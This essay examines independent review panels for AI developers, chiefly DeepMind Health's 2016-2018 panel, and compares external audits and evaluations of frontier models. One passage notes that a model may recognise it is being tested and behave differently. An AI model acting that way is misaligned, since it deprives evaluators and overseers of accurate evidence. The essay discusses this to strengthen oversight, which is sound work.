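# Independent public-interest review panels for AI developers: their terms, their access and their effects

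## What a public-interest review panel is

A public-interest review panel is a standing group of outsiders who examine a company's conduct on the public's behalf and report on it. The fullest example among developers of artificial intelligence (AI) is the nine-member panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, the health-care arm of the London company DeepMind, from 2016 to 2018. Other developers have tried related arrangements, including ethics boards, audits they paid for themselves and, in 2026, outside evaluators working in their offices.

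All of these respond to the same difficulty, which is that the facts that would show whether an AI developer takes care are mostly held inside the company, such as what its own safety tests found, or who approved a release over whose objections. The company cannot publish everything, because some of the material is commercially valuable and some would help criminals get around the safeguards. Much of it would also mean little to a lay reader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent experts should see the confidential material and publish findings that everyone else can rely on.

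Outsiders have usually had to ask developers for permission, though. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the companies acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened them less commercially. Much outside review of AI companies is voluntary in the sense that no law requires it and the company can end it.

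### Five features

A panel in the full sense has a written mandate that states what it is to examine and in whose interest. It has money that it can spend without asking permission, so it can hire its own lawyer or security firm. It has access to people and material that the public cannot reach, and it may publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Its members do not work for the company or answer to it, and they lose nothing that the company controls if they write a harsh report.

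In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Julian Huppert claims that most of this was true of the DeepMind Health panel, which he chaired, and that the panel was therefore more than "ethics-washing", a show of ethics that deflects criticism.

The features depend on one another. Without the right to publish, reviewers with wide access are in effect consultants. If they may publish anything but see only press releases, they are commentators, and their freedom poses little risk to the company. Freedom to publish can also limit access. Huppert's panel had no duty of confidentiality, so it could not hear about some matters at DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, that required a non-disclosure agreement (a contract to keep information secret).

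### Boards, audits, evaluations and inspectors

An advisory board advises a company, which may ignore the advice and does not have to disclose it. One example was Google's external advisory council on AI ethics, which the company announced and dissolved in the spring of 2019.

An audit is an outsider's check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. A company that commissions its own audit picks the auditors and usually has a large say in what they check. The hiring-software firm pymetrics, for instance, paid university computer scientists to check its product for discrimination.

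An evaluation of a model tests what the model can do or tends to do, and it need not have a pass mark. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. They reserve "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, and the audits they propose combine the two.

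Unlike all of these, a government inspector gets power from the law. Bank supervisors, for example, have a legal right to enter a bank, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew on the comparison with bank supervisors in September 2026 when he promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named. The objection is right about power, however good the evaluators are, and it applies equally to a voluntary panel.

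The categories overlap in practice. A panel can commission an audit, and an evaluator can publish as freely as a panel. Companies usually call outside assessment "third-party", but the term doesn't settle how independent the assessors are. Harrington and Vermeulen use it only for research that is fully independent of the developer, and call research that the developer authorises and helps with "second-party". By their definition, a panel that a company invites in is second-party, even if the company has no control over what the panel writes.

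### What the terms of reference must settle

The terms of reference are the document that fixes a panel's mandate, membership, money, access, duties and end date. Outsiders rarely see the equivalent for frontier AI companies, those with the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues found that such companies mostly admit assessors under one-off confidential contracts. Seven questions bring out the differences between one arrangement and another, from DeepMind Health to METR:

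1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays them, and who pays for the work they commission?
3. What may they examine?
4. Whom may they interview?
5. What must they publish?
6. What may the company cut?
7. Who can end the arrangement?

The oldest worry about independence is payment. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which passed audits before they collapsed, as a warning of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. For more searching audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. One of the conditions in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Other kinds of ties are harder to rule out by contract. Gyges criticises METR partly for friendships with AI company staff and a shared research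 centre.

A right to examine something is weak if the company can refuse without consequence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes to an independent mediator and having auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors already do.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, announced a framework for AI audits in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that requires auditors' findings and recommendations to be public. But almost nobody wants everything published. UK AISI describes a paper in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but still lets evaluators withhold some material, such as test data on biological weapons and methods of defeating a model's safeguards.

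The sixth question depends on the difference between a redaction right, which lets a company remove specified information but leaves the conclusions intact, and editorial control, which lets it change or block the conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has kept a redaction right over METR's embedded team. A reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained dangerous instructions or an embarrassing fact. It helps a good deal if the reviewers may say that the company made a cut and whether they agreed with it.

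The last question affects all the others. If a company can stop a review at will, reviewers who want to return the next year have a reason to soften their criticism, and a promise of editorial freedom does not fully remove that pressure.

### Access to a model

At minimum, a reviewer can use the finished product through its public interface, as any customer can. Charnock and colleagues list three problems with having only this access. The product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, usage limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result, and the tester's findings come too late to affect the release.

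Access to unreleased versions deals with much of this. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. The tester can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or by getting permission to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. Reading the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer also helps, because it can show that a model is withholding information.

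A deeper level of access includes the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A tester who can work with the weights can trace what happens inside the model as it answers, search for failures far more efficiently than by trial and error, and retrain the model slightly to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. Training records, which are separate from the weights, show what data the developer used, what it filtered out and what its own tests found. A tester can't reliably learn any of this by asking the model questions.

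Specialists have colour names for these levels, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrowed from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means entering questions and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, and white-box access is full access to them. The paper also adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Papers apply these labels differently. Casper and colleagues class retraining as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put its simpler forms under grey-box. Charnock and colleagues class the reasoning text as black-box material, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. A statement that reviewers had "grey-box access" therefore means little without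 a list of what they received.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which yields evidence about the system people will use. Casper and colleagues think such access falls well short of what a rigorous audit needs. There are too many possible inputs to sample, the tester cannot examine a filter apart from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers and leave the flaw in place. These positions are compatible, since a minimum for an informative audit can be too little for a rigorous one. Deeper access increases the risk of theft or leaks. As a partial remedy, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any tests they like on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights.

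The time available limits all of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Access to an organisation

A model can pass every test even when its developer behaves badly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. First, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Second, some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. Third, many risks depend on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of drawing a false conclusion about the whole from a correct finding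 about one part. For example, an auditor might find that a company's best-known product is well guarded and conclude that all its systems are, when an internal tool with wider permissions is not.

Access to the organisation means access to its documents, staff, internal messages and premises, so that reviewers can check each source against the others. For example, a written policy may state that a safety committee approves every release. The committee's minutes show whether it met, internal messages show whether the launch date had been fixed before the meeting, and an interview may reveal that nobody at the meeting felt able to object. Brundage and colleagues also list attending meetings, walking through a process step by step and talking casually with employees.

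A January 2026 paper ranks audits by how far the auditor must take the company's word. At the lowest of four levels, auditors spend a few weeks or months, mostly on one system, and accept the company's statements largely at face value. Second-level audits take months and rely mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves, though only from samples. At the third level, auditors may look into anything over several years, and the fourth aims to catch deliberate deception. According to the paper, only the lowest level was already achievable. The paper's rough cost estimate was $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement at that level, rising to several million dollars a year at the highest. For a panel of part-time members, these figures matter as much as the wording of its access rights, because members can use a right to see everything only as far as their time, skill and money allow.

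### Trust and trustworthiness

People who favour outside review often say it will build trust. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together government AI bodies, calls third-party evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' association, speaks of building confidence in safety claims. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, however, describes the aim of having more trust as misconceived in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*

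O'Neill argues that trust is something other people give or withhold, and that it does them good only when they place it well. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted too much, while parents who refused the measles vaccine trusted too little and put their children at risk. She therefore focuses on trustworthiness, meaning whether a person or institution deserves trust on a particular matter. Opinion polls are no evidence of trustworthiness, and it is hard to establish because the untrustworthy have every reason to hide. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that an audit is worth having only if it helps to support and reveal trustworthiness, and that an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having at all. Huppert describes his panel's purpose in similar terms, saying that the company would demonstrate that it deserved trust or, if it did not, the reviewers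 would show that too.

O'Neill thinks any system of accountability can do two separate jobs: give institutions a reason to behave better, and give non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system may do one and fail at the other. Her example is the medical consent form, which doctors must use even when they are perfectly trustworthy, and which many patients cannot understand. A technical report on a model's safeguards could similarly prompt real repairs without giving the public information it can use.

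One empirical question about review panels is whether review changes the company's conduct. A list of improvements made after a critical report is weak evidence, because a company willing to invite reviewers may have planned the improvements anyway. A good test needs some idea of what would have happened without the review. O'Neill thought this kind of research was far more useful than surveys of trust, but also far more difficult.

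The other is whether publishing the results changes how much people trust the company, and whether trust rises after a good report and falls after a bad one. Surveys are the usual way to measure this, but O'Neill observed in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), drawn from her BBC Reith Lectures, that people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often keep relying on it when they could avoid it. What people say about an AI company after reading a report may likewise be a poor guide to whether they keep using its products.

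## How the DeepMind Health panel was set up, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 and announced a panel of independent reviewers at the same time. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to hospital patients who may have acute kidney injury. DeepMind had been working on the app since the previous summer with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), and in late 2015 it had received the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing. The decision to share those records, which caused most of the later controversy, came before the panel existed.

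The panel also started slowly. Business Insider's *A startup owned by Google is about to be scrutinised for processing* (2016) reported in late April that the members had not yet met officially, although DeepMind promised four meetings a year on its website. They first met in June.

### The members

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led the health unit, chose all nine reviewers. In a foreword to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), he wrote that he first chose the fields he wanted to cover, such as clinical outcomes and human factors (the study of how equipment and working conditions lead people to make mistakes), and then looked for outstanding people in each. He wanted reviewers known for integrity who "could be angry and critical", and he wrote that he had known none of them beforehand.

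The panel had nine members. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, directed the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge. Richard Horton was the editor of *The Lancet*, Mike Bracken had been the government's chief digital officer, and Eileen Burbidge was a venture capitalist. The other five were Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Donal O'Donoghue, Matthew Taylor and John Tooke.

An executive who picks his own critics will tend to pick people who think the project is worth improving, even if he wants them to shout at him, as Suleyman may well have. Anyone who believed that a Google company should not hold hospital records at all was unlikely to get a seat. Quartz reported in July 2017 that none of the panel's nine members specialised in data protection law, which the Royal Free had broken by handing over the records. Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection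 Officers, wanted DeepMind to appoint a specialist.

The panel called the selection method ad hoc and asked for suggestions. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments to the Science Media Centre, praised the reviewers' freedom and budget but wanted an open application process in future. Huppert raised the problem again after the panel had closed, asking why the public should have trusted these particular people as its proxies.

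The members elected Huppert as chair without the company's involvement. They insisted that every reviewer declare their interests, and they published the declarations with the report.

### The terms in the first year

The fullest example of a review panel for an AI developer began without terms of reference, and hardly any of the arrangement was in writing. By the panel's own account, DeepMind deliberately created it "without rules, a model or a modus operandi" and left the members to work these out. Its agreement with the company was what Suleyman called "a simple pledge", which he offered instead of the long non-disclosure agreements that companies usually require. He reasoned that a company that wants good people to trust it should trust them first, though he admitted that DeepMind's lawyers took some convincing.

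According to the panel's 2017 report, the agreement stated that members were not bound by secrecy rules and could speak to the press "however and whenever we wish". They had their own secretariat, set their own agenda and timetable, and could hire any expert without the company's approval. In return, their only duty was to publish a report every year.

The panel had no written mandate, so people described its job in different ways. Suleyman wrote of a "safe space for critical comment" in which the company could share its mistakes. The 2017 report put more weight on the public and conceded that a panel of uncritical cheerleaders would not deserve the public's trust. In July 2016, the month after the panel first met, Huppert emailed medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group that had complained to regulators about Streams. He wrote that part of the panel's job was to examine the company's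 handling of patient data and "to confirm that it complies" with the strictest standards of ethics and regulation, a phrase that presupposes compliance. He added that, from what the members had seen so far, they believed DeepMind had been honest and was willing to stay within the law. medConfidential published the email a year later, after the data protection regulator had ruled against the Royal Free, in a statement that attacked the panel for avoiding everything the company had done wrong.

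A written mandate would have settled whether the panel's first duty was to help the company improve or to inform the public. Critics could then have held the panel to that duty, though a mandate would not have made anyone braver.

The right to hire outside specialists was the strongest of the panel's first-year terms, and the panel used it heavily. To check the security of Streams, the panel asked three firms for quotations and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the review and went inside the data centre. DeepMind paid through the panel's budget but took no part in choosing the firm. For legal advice, the panel hired Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve and wrote the questions itself, including whether DeepMind's redactions to its published NHS contracts were justified. Huppert doubts that DeepMind knew whom the panel had hired until afterwards, but it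 must have found out before the lawyers finished, because it gave them the unredacted documents and offered to answer their questions.

Huppert says that DeepMind had no say in what the panel wrote. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) mentions that Suleyman wrote his foreword to the panel's report before he had read the report.

The panel had to publish a report every year, but no rule set the report's contents or standard of evidence, and the first one appeared 17 months after the launch. A duty to publish is still more useful to reviewers than permission, because choosing to publish looks like a hostile act that somebody has to justify. Nobody had to justify this report, since the company had asked for one every year.

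### What the panel could see

According to Huppert, who gives the most exact account of the panel's access, members could have any information they wanted from DeepMind Health except confidential patient data. The second annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) describes the access as "broad", and the company called it "unrestricted" in a statement reproduced in the same report.

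The reviewers saw material that the public could not, including the unredacted NHS contracts and letters that the company, the Royal Free and two official watchdogs had exchanged about the data transfer. Quartz reported that they also had special access to technical systems and staff. *Key Q&A for media*, a briefing on the contract that replaced the original Royal Free agreement, says they could examine the log of every access to patient data and the software that processed the data.

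The panel's remit covered only DeepMind, one of the two parties to the data deal. It had no role in judging the Royal Free, the other party, and did not discuss the transfer with the hospital. First Base likewise looked only at systems entirely under DeepMind's control. The panel knew that the law firm Linklaters was auditing the hospital's use of Streams, but had not seen the results when its 2018 report went to press.

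Limited time and expertise also constrained the members. They acknowledged that they could not assess the security of the Streams app themselves. At the press briefing for the first report, Burbidge told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative then told Quartz that she might have misspoken and that the app used none. Quartz took this as a sign that the panel had not understood the company's work. That judgment seems harsh, since the report correctly states that Streams did not use machine learning. The panel's reply to another question from Quartz, about DeepMind's original intentions for the hospital data, is harder to excuse. The panel said it had not talked to DeepMind about how the company's plans for the Royal Free had changed over time. Nothing in the terms stopped the members from asking, and critics had been asking for more than a year.

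### The budget

DeepMind Health gave the panel £50,000 a year, which paid for the secretariat and outside experts. The panel had full control over how to spend it. In the first year it spent £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference.

Besides the legal opinion and the security tests, the panel commissioned clinical assessments of three projects, a study of how easy the app was to use safely, and a review of the company's work with patients. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the least searching kind of AI audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, several times the panel's total spending in a year. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the work depended on people who charged little or nothing.

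The panel could spend up to £50,000 without anyone's permission. To spend more, as it did, it had to ask the company it was reviewing. DeepMind agreed, and the panel thanked it in the report. Suleyman had promised more funding if the panel required it, and the company gave assurances that this would continue, but these assurances were weaker than a right to the money. DeepMind seems to have behaved generously, but a company that didn't want a particular investigation could have refused the extra money without explicitly restricting what the panel could examine.

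### Unpaid reviewers

The members were unpaid, "as a marker of independence" in the panel's words, so nobody could accuse them of protecting a fee. But by the end of the first year the panel had decided that this arrangement could not last. Some members were losing money by taking part, and those whose employers would not donate their time could not give the work enough hours. "As chair I put in a huge amount of time," Huppert told Quartz.

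Unpaid reviewers can still have personal interests at stake. The panel's members gained some standing from their association with a celebrated company, and they might have lost it by denouncing the whole venture. Unpaid panels also tend to consist of people with comfortable incomes or employers who give them time for the work. If reviewers are too busy to read the documents, they are a weak check on the company.

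In its 2017 report, the panel considered four options for members' pay. DeepMind could pay each member an honorarium for committing their time, much as government-funded public bodies pay their board members. A foundation with an interest in corporate transparency could pay instead, which would be more independent, though the panel expected people to ask why a charity should save DeepMind money. DeepMind could give to a charity on each member's behalf, which would weaken the financial incentive, but then only people who could afford to work for free could join. Or the members could remain unpaid and accept the effect on recruitment and morale.

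The panel preferred the honorarium, with the option of passing it to a charity, but said that payment by DeepMind had to come with fixed terms of office and a more independent way of appointing members. These conditions make sense because a fee from the company does limited damage if the company can't choose who receives it or cut it off early.

In its formal reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health, a subsidiary of Google, agreed to pay the panel's members, who had been working unpaid. The two sides settled on £6,157 a year each, the standard pay of a non-executive director of an NHS body. At that rate, the work of the nine members was worth £55,413 a year, £5,413 more than the panel's entire operating budget of £50,000, even without the extra payment the panel proposed for the chair. Paying the fees from that budget would have left nothing for a secretary or a security firm.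 To pay its members and keep its old budget for investigations, the panel would have needed at least £105,413 a year, more than twice what DeepMind had first set aside.

### The terms by 2018

In its reply, the company also promised written terms of reference by October 2017. The 2018 report lists what the two sides had agreed by June 2018, and some of it falls short of what the panel had wanted.

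| Term | First year | What the panel asked for in 2017 | Position by June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of service | One year | Three years, staggered, with one extension at most | One year, with a suggested appointment of up to three, possibly extendable |
| Choice of members | Suleyman, personally | A less ad hoc method | The chair and a DeepMind representative nominate; DeepMind's Head of Applied AI decides |
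| Pay | None | An honorarium | £6,157 a year, with a proposed premium for the chair |
| Publishing outside the annual report | No restriction | No change requested | At least five working days' notice to DeepMind, and a chance to respond |

The length of a term matters because it determines when a reviewer comes up for renewal. A reviewer guaranteed three years can write two harsh reports before anyone considers renewal. With a one-year appointment that may be extended to three, renewal comes up every year, and the published terms do not make clear who decides it. In 2017 DeepMind told the panel that it agreed with the recommendation of three-year terms, so the final wording looks like a retreat. The reports give no reason for the change, and the panel accepted it.

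Giving the chair a part in nominations was an improvement on 2016, when Suleyman had simply chosen the members. But the company now had a voice at both stages, and the Head of Applied AI made the final decision. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) describes Suleyman as the head of DeepMind's applied division at the time, so the man who had picked the first panel could veto any addition to it, although the new procedure looked more independent. There is no sign that he used this power to bring in friends. The three new members in 2018 were David Lock, a senior barrister; Maxine Mackintosh of OneHealthTech; and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices. They replaced Bracken, Bromiley and Horton, which kept turnover within the panel's proposed limit of a third a year. Even unused, the veto could still have influenced appointments if the chair stopped suggesting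 people who were likely to be rejected.

These two terms affect how the honorarium should be judged, because the panel had accepted company money on the understanding that tenure and appointments would become more secure, and they became only partly so. I would not expect £6,157 to lead a former MP or a leading editor to soften a report, but the fee mattered most to the people the unpaid system had kept out. The only other obligation attached to the fee was to attend at least three of the four meetings each year, which seems harmless and probably useful.

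DeepMind asked for the notice period of five working days, which applied to anything the reviewers meant to publish about what they had learned, apart from the annual report. It gave the company no power to change the text, and advance notice with a right of reply is an ordinary courtesy among journalists and auditors. Notice can also catch errors, as the confusion over AI in Streams suggests. But it delayed publication. If a scandal broke on a Monday, the reviewers could not publish their own analysis until the following Monday, and by then the company would have had time to put out its version. The reviewers' original freedom to speak "whenever" no longer applied to written conclusions. It is unclear from the wording whether they also had to wait before speaking to a journalist who called.

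Even after these changes, the panel was unusual. In 2017 it knew of no other company with anything similar. A year later it knew of one, the digital identity firm Yoti, which had a Guardian Council.

### The cost of having no secrecy clause

The panel's members were not bound by non-disclosure agreements, and this was the main difference between them and a company's advisers. It also meant that they could not have access to some of the business of Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google. Huppert later wrote that the same restriction applied to matters involving certain other organisations.

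Part of the obstacle was that some information was not DeepMind's to share, however open it wanted to be. If a supplier showed DeepMind its prices under a non-disclosure agreement, DeepMind could pass them only to people who accepted the same obligation, and the reviewers had accepted none. Alphabet's unannounced plans raised a similar difficulty, since the parent company had made no promise to the panel.

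The panel's evidence was weakest on the public's main worry about DeepMind Health, its connection with Google. In its first report, the panel wrote that the company did not share its data with Google "as far as we can ascertain". In its second, it asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could undo. The report's pages on Alphabet answer neither question and do not mention that secrecy rules had closed some of the parent company's business to the panel. Instead, the members had assurances from Suleyman. Huppert told Bloomberg that these concerned independence from Alphabet and Google over data, and that DeepMind needed to put them into a binding, public form that would survive Suleyman's departure. Five months later, as Research Professional News reported, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the health unit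 to Google, a move that also ended the panel.

Signing a standard non-disclosure agreement might not have been better. The reviewers might have learned of Alphabet's plans and been unable to disclose them, while the public took their silence for approval. A panel that learns something in confidence can still object in private or resign, but information it can never make public is of limited use if its purpose is to inform outsiders.

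DeepMind let the panel's members read unredacted contracts even though no clause bound them to secrecy. The members did not publish the hidden passages, and they held back from comment that might prejudice the regulator's investigation. DeepMind relied on their discretion, and the 2017 report says that the company would not have given such extensive access without trusting them to behave responsibly. But a company can withdraw its trust from a reviewer who embarrasses it, and the arrangement could not help with secrets that belonged to someone else. A narrow agreement might have worked for those secrets. The reviewers would have promised to keep specified material from Alphabet or a third party confidential, while remaining free to publish their conclusions and to tell the public that they had seen something they could not describe.

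## What the DeepMind Health panel found, and how it ended

### The Royal Free records

The Royal Free sent DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test Streams without asking or telling the patients. Its eight-page contract for the transfer was with Google UK, not DeepMind.

*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) describes the records the hospital handed over, which covered every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years, the results of every blood test from the previous five years, and procedures unrelated to kidneys, such as setting broken bones. Julia Powles was a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who had revealed the scale of the transfer in *New Scientist* in April 2016. DeepMind had not mentioned it when announcing the project two months earlier.

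Powles and Hodson's main argument concerns consent. In British practice, a hospital may share a patient's record without asking the patient when the recipient is helping to care for them, because doctors can assume that the patient would agree. The Royal Free and DeepMind relied on this rule for everyone in the data. But by the hospital's own figure, acute kidney injury affects about one inpatient in six, so DeepMind may have had no role in the care of as many as five-sixths of the patients. Powles and Hodson concede that the boundary is hard to draw, since an app that watches for kidney injury does something even for patients who never develop it. But the data also included people who had never had a blood test, had left the hospital for good or had died, and it is much harder to see what the app could do for them.

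Powles and Hodson also objected to the breadth of the contract. DeepMind said publicly that it was building a kidney app, but the contract let it build diagnostic tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems". The contract did not restrict the use of AI on the records or set out how Google would keep them separate from the other personal data it held. DeepMind had promised never to link the records to Google accounts or products. Powles and Hodson had no reason to doubt that it meant this, but they found little or no legal foundation for the promise.

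According to *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), DeepMind made a formal complaint to the journal that published the article, and its clinical lead, Dominic King, sent the editor a response in May 2017. A company may answer its critics, but DeepMind was objecting to the publication of a critique by two people outside the group of reviewers Suleyman had recruited, even though he had chosen reviewers who could be angry with him.

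By then the contract was no longer in force. DeepMind and the hospital had replaced it in November 2016 with agreements that the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel called "much improved". The panel wrote that the replacement followed the criticism in *New Scientist* and other media. It was the most important correction in the affair, and it came eight months before the panel published anything.

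### The legal opinion and the regulator's ruling

The panel asked its lawyers at Mills & Reeve whether DeepMind had broken the Data Protection Act or breached confidence, and whether it was a data controller or a data processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The distinction mattered a great deal because only the controller was liable for a breach at the time, as ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* explained.

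Mills & Reeve concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the hospital or breached confidence. The panel inferred that the hospital was legally responsible for any data protection failings, and declined to comment on them further. The lawyers did fault DeepMind for doing too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

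The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, announced its own ruling two days before the panel's report came out. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had failed to comply with the Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients about the test. A note by the law firm HSF Kramer, *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), lists at least four ways the hospital fell short. The ICO fined nobody, but it asked the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an outside audit.

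The panel's findings are compatible with the regulator's, although ITPro contrasted them. The ICO also treated DeepMind as a processor that followed the hospital's instructions, as DeepMind (2017) pointed out. Both conclusions concern legal liability, but the public also wanted to know why an AI company needed all those records and what it had hoped to do with them. Huppert recalls complaints that DeepMind had more control over the data than a processor is allowed. The wording that Powles and Hodson found in the 2015 contract gives those complaints some support, since a firm that can build tools for any part of the body seems to be doing more than following a hospital's instructions.

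Readers could not judge how Mills & Reeve had dealt with this point, because the panel summarised the firm's opinion in a few paragraphs and left it out of an appendix of more than twenty documents. Huppert says the panel would have published the lawyers' conclusions whatever they were, and there is no reason to disbelieve him, but the public was not given the reasoning behind those conclusions on the most disputed question.

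The audit that the ICO had asked for appeared in June 2018. The Royal Free London had commissioned it from the law firm Linklaters and said the firm had found the hospital's use of Streams lawful. In a late addition to its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel noted that this agreed with its own legal advice from Mills & Reeve. That overstated the agreement, because Mills & Reeve had examined DeepMind's position and Linklaters had examined the hospital's.

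In August 2018 Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised the health service on confidentiality, wrote to the Information Commissioner to state her "fundamental disagreement" with a central claim of Linklaters' audit (National Data Guardian, 2018). Linklaters had argued that sharing a record breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable clinician. Caldicott thought the test should be what a patient would reasonably expect. She also repeated what she had told the hospital in February 2017, that testing the app's safety on 1.6 million identifiable records could not count as direct care, because nobody could yet rely on the app to treat anyone.

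A year later, in its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO agreed with Caldicott on the test for confidentiality and called the audit's approach inconsistent with accepted thinking. It also reported that the hospital had done everything asked of it and that the regulator had no remaining concerns about the current use of data in Streams. The last legal challenge was a claim against Google on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The High Court struck it out in 2023, as *Private by default* recounts, because the patients had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy. The panel's narrow finding that the law did not hold DeepMind responsible has survived, but the panel had chosen to express no view on whether the transfer was proper.

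### The security review and the other expert reports

The panel's security work was much stronger. First Base Technologies found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. Eight of the low-severity vulnerabilities were in the web API, which Streams uses to exchange data with other systems, and two were in the iPhone app. The medium-severity one was in DeepMind's server configuration. First Base found no faults in the data centre or in the company's methods of writing software.

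The faults were modest. For example, Streams stored an access token on the phone instead of making users log in regularly, and a skilled attacker might have extracted a user name from it. Requiring a password at every use would have removed this weakness, but the panel recognised that this could slow down a doctor in an emergency, and suggested fingerprint or voice checks. The medium-rated fault was that any user on the network could supposedly alter certain files. DeepMind Health replied that a user would first have to be logged in to the server, that it tightly controlled those logins, and that there was no material risk, but it agreed to reduce the number of such files.

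According to Huppert, the panel published the full First Base review, including the faults it found. He later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same, and it said it had no need to because it knew its software was secure. He replied, in effect, that he would rather buy from a company that admits to small failings than from one that claims without proof to have none. Publishing the full review was the closest the panel came to giving outsiders usable evidence of trustworthiness, because a sceptic with some technical knowledge could compare the panel's favourable summary with the testers' own report.

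The panel asked the medical royal colleges, professional bodies for specialists, to suggest clinical reviewers. These reviewers saw potential in all three projects (Streams, reading eye scans and planning radiotherapy), but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new system into a hospital. They could not assess how well the products worked in practice because nobody had finished a full evaluation, and the panel was still waiting for one in June 2018. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) came out in July 2019, after the panel had ended. Suleyman and King were among its authors.

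A specialist consultancy, Hu-Tech, examined how easily staff could make mistakes with Streams. It found that clinicians could not use the screen in surgical gloves. It asked for a warning when a phone lost its signal, and for a way to manage large numbers of alerts so that tired staff did not start ignoring them. It also wanted further work on a button labelled "Will you see this person". The panel's experts later called the button potentially ambiguous, and that kind of ambiguity can leave two doctors each thinking the other has gone to the patient.

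### What became of the 2017 recommendations

DeepMind Health answered the first report point by point in July 2017, and the panel returned to most of its recommendations a year later. The last column of the table compares what the panel asked for with what had happened by June 2018.

| What the panel asked for in 2017 | The company's reply | Position by June 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all future public-sector contracts, with few or no redactions | Agreed; it had already published three | Contracts with Taunton and Yeovil hospitals online | Done |
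| Fix all the security faults | Promised to address every one | Some fixes finished, several still planned | Partly done |
| Develop a strategy for public engagement | Promised patient events, a better website and work with partners | Large listening programme and a patient group, but no plan for following up | Partly done |
| Explain the link with Google to the public | Acknowledged the criticism; offered clearer information about its work in general | Panel found the gap as "conspicuous by its absence" as before | Not done |
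| Make Streams easier to use safely (Hu-Tech's advice) | No item-by-item reply | Ambiguous button replaced; work on alerts and an Android version continuing | Partly done |
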